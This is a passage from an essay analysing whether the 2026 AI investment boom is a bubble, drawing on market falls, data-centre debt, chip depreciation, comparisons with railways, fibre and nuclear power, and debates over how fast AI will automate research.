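| CoreWeave | 44.8% | Start of 2026 to the November sell-off |

In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares were offered at $83, rose 17.1% on their first day and fell 8.5% on their second, when they at one point came within five cents of the offer price, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发*.

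Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in the same week, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its shares fell 23%. Croucher attributes part of the fall to the company's own troubles. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had quit amid a scandal, and American regulators were looking into its accounts. The board reinstated Huang the following Monday, and the shares rose sharply that day.

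Interest rates also contributed. The ten-year government bond yielded nearly 5%, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. If the discount rate rises from 5% to 6%, $100 due in ten years loses about 9% of its present value, and $100 due in twenty years loses about 17%. Such a rise would hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, but it is too small to halve Nvidia's value.

Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts good business news and falling share prices for a technology on its way to wide adoption. The next fall fits the theory less well because it followed news of weaker demand. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia lost almost 8% and CoreWeave 12%. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also cites an Associated Press headline that most American shares rose that day. If AI had become a risk to the whole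 economy, other shares should have tended to fall too. A single day is little evidence about either point, and Nvidia also had a late regulatory filing to explain.

OpenAI's shortfall could mean that people want less AI than it expected, or that they are buying it from other companies. Anthropic's shares rose 4% on 4 December, and Deutscher suggests that investors may have seen OpenAI's difficulty in raising money as good for Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly cut the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. At its peak, eToys was worth more than 250 times its revenue.

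### Debt and the data centres

The European Central Bank is more worried about how companies are paying for AI than about whether it works. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, accepts that AI may bring large productivity gains but warns that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment) turned negative in 2026 for most of the big American cloud companies, which are borrowing to cover the gap.

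Much of the obligation doesn't appear on balance sheets. A cloud company may promise to rent a data centre from an owner who borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the cloud company doesn't have to record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building. The European Central Bank estimated that eight large companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments by the middle of 2026 (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

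Demand is hard to measure too, because some suppliers finance their customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though the money was originally its own. Nvidia's doubled revenue is therefore weaker evidence of demand than doubled revenue at a company whose buyers use their own money, but nobody outside the companies involved knows how much weaker.

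Warren and Gildea offer more reassuring estimates, at least for now. They calculate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. The railways of 1849 and the fibre networks of 2001 had far lower coverage. But to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue has to grow by 64% a year, or 2.7-fold in total. Starting from 143% coverage, this implies the yearly cost will almost quadruple. If revenue grew by only 40% a year, it would cover about 73% of the cost. Companies could still cancel some of their chip orders, whereas British railway shareholders could not easily back out once a line was half built.

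The estimate also has the same problem as the ECB's. When an AI company rents computing power with its investors' money, the rent counts as infrastructure revenue, whether or not payments from the company's own customers could cover it.

Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, which raises the annual cost of AI infrastructure. Landoni and Wang, in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, discuss a widely shared calculation that spread the $400 billion invested in AI infrastructure in 2025 over ten years, or $40 billion a year. Most estimates give chips a life of three to six years. Spread over four years, the same investment would cost $100 billion a year. The true figure lies in between, since buildings and power connections last much longer than chips.

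Baker has no doubt that the AI boom is a bubble and thinks the sooner it bursts the better. Baker argues that it misdirects money, much as bad central planners might by investing in antiquated factories, and that the damage grows with the bubble. This criticism would stand even if AI turned out to be very useful, because it concerns what else investors could have funded. Baker also says that pension funds and ordinary savers will share the losses. In October, when CoreWeave's cost of long-term borrowing passed 16%, Baker (2026) doubted in *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* that a heavy borrower could have a workable business at such rates.

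The investor Paul Kedrosky sees AI as the latest in a line of building booms, from canals to fibre, that caused huge losses but often left something useful. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) adds that most Western bubbles have involved one or two of four forces (government, technology, property and credit), but the AI bubble involves all four. Kedrosky thinks this combination makes the bubble faster and gives it more ways to fail.

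Wang and Chen judge each part of the industry separately. Writing in May, before the sell-off, they found that the large chip and infrastructure companies had strong earnings, but they saw signs of a bubble in privately held AI developers, app makers with thin profits, and speculative data centres. Nvidia's later fall shows that real profits are poor protection against a crash, but it doesn't by itself refute their findings, because the earnings that would show whether its shares were overpriced haven't been reported yet.

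### Against the failed technologies

AI has growing revenue, falling prices and uses across many occupations. Airships, Concorde and 3D television never had all three, which counts against grouping AI with them. The mathematical results also distinguish AI from expert systems, which disappointed because they could do little beyond what specialists had already told them. No specialist could have told Claude how to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

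The sceptics' best remaining evidence is about reliability and value. If companies are paying for AI mainly because their competitors are, use could fall when budgets tighten, and OpenAI's slowdown might be the start of that. Marcus expected the AI bubble to collapse in 2026, and share prices partly support his forecast, but it was less about use. AI has hundreds of millions of regular users and could lose half its revenue while remaining far larger than expert systems ever were.

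The comparison with nuclear power is harder to dismiss. Nuclear power also worked and sold well, and its role became large but far smaller than its promoters had hoped. The same could happen to AI if errors kept it to tasks that people can easily check. Programming, translation and parts of mathematics would change a great deal, but most other work would change little. The current figures don't rule this out, though falling costs make it less likely than it was for American reactors.

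### Against the delayed successes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for grouping AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adapting to those products. Hospitals, banks and airlines have good reasons to be cautious. Passing a professional exam is weak evidence that a model can do the professional's job.

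Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Productivity has barely changed, big companies hesitated, and AI tutors that work in one setting fail in another. Even the mathematical proofs fit better than they may seem to, because mathematics has almost none of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A checker can accept a proof in a day, nobody has to redesign a factory, and a mistake injures no one, so rapid progress in mathematics doesn't imply rapid change in medicine or law.

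The speed of uptake is evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view, or at least against the comparison with electricity. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5% to half of American factory power. ChatGPT gained 800 million weekly users in under three years, and even forecasters who expected fast revenue growth in 2025 underestimated it. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that having many users isn't the same as changing how people work, and the low share of working hours spent using AI in 2024 supports them. Updated figures for that share would test their view better than any count of users. A rise to 20% or 30% by 2028 would be much faster than their account suggests.

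### Where AI fits neither class

The economist Brad DeLong (2025) expected AI's infrastructure and capabilities to persist even if many investors lost money. Buildings, power lines and the knowledge of how to train models will last, but a chip bought in 2026 may be nearly worthless by 2031. By contrast, railway track laid in 1847 was still carrying trains decades later, and internet ducts laid around 2000 could take new fibre. Demand for AI therefore has to catch up within a few years if anyone is to benefit from surplus chips. The short life of chips also helps the industry, because a glut would largely disappear within about five years, while some of the surplus fibre stayed unused for much longer.

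The more important difference is that people are using AI to improve AI. Railways carried iron for more railways, and engineers used the internet to design better networks, but people still had to do the thinking. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

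People who expect AGI soon think both groups of past technologies understate AI's potential effects, because AI could speed up its own development. Fusion and 3D television couldn't do this, and the internet could do it only by helping people communicate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he had changed his mind on these grounds, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

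Much of this disagreement is about bottlenecks. If AI could do half the work of AI research instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI did 90% of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The speedup therefore depends mostly on the last few per cent of the work, which may include choosing which ideas are worth testing and waiting for experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips.

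Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method suggests that current models are strong at the parts of research with a clear score and weak at the rest. Two newer models did better on the test, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun in November, the same month Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.
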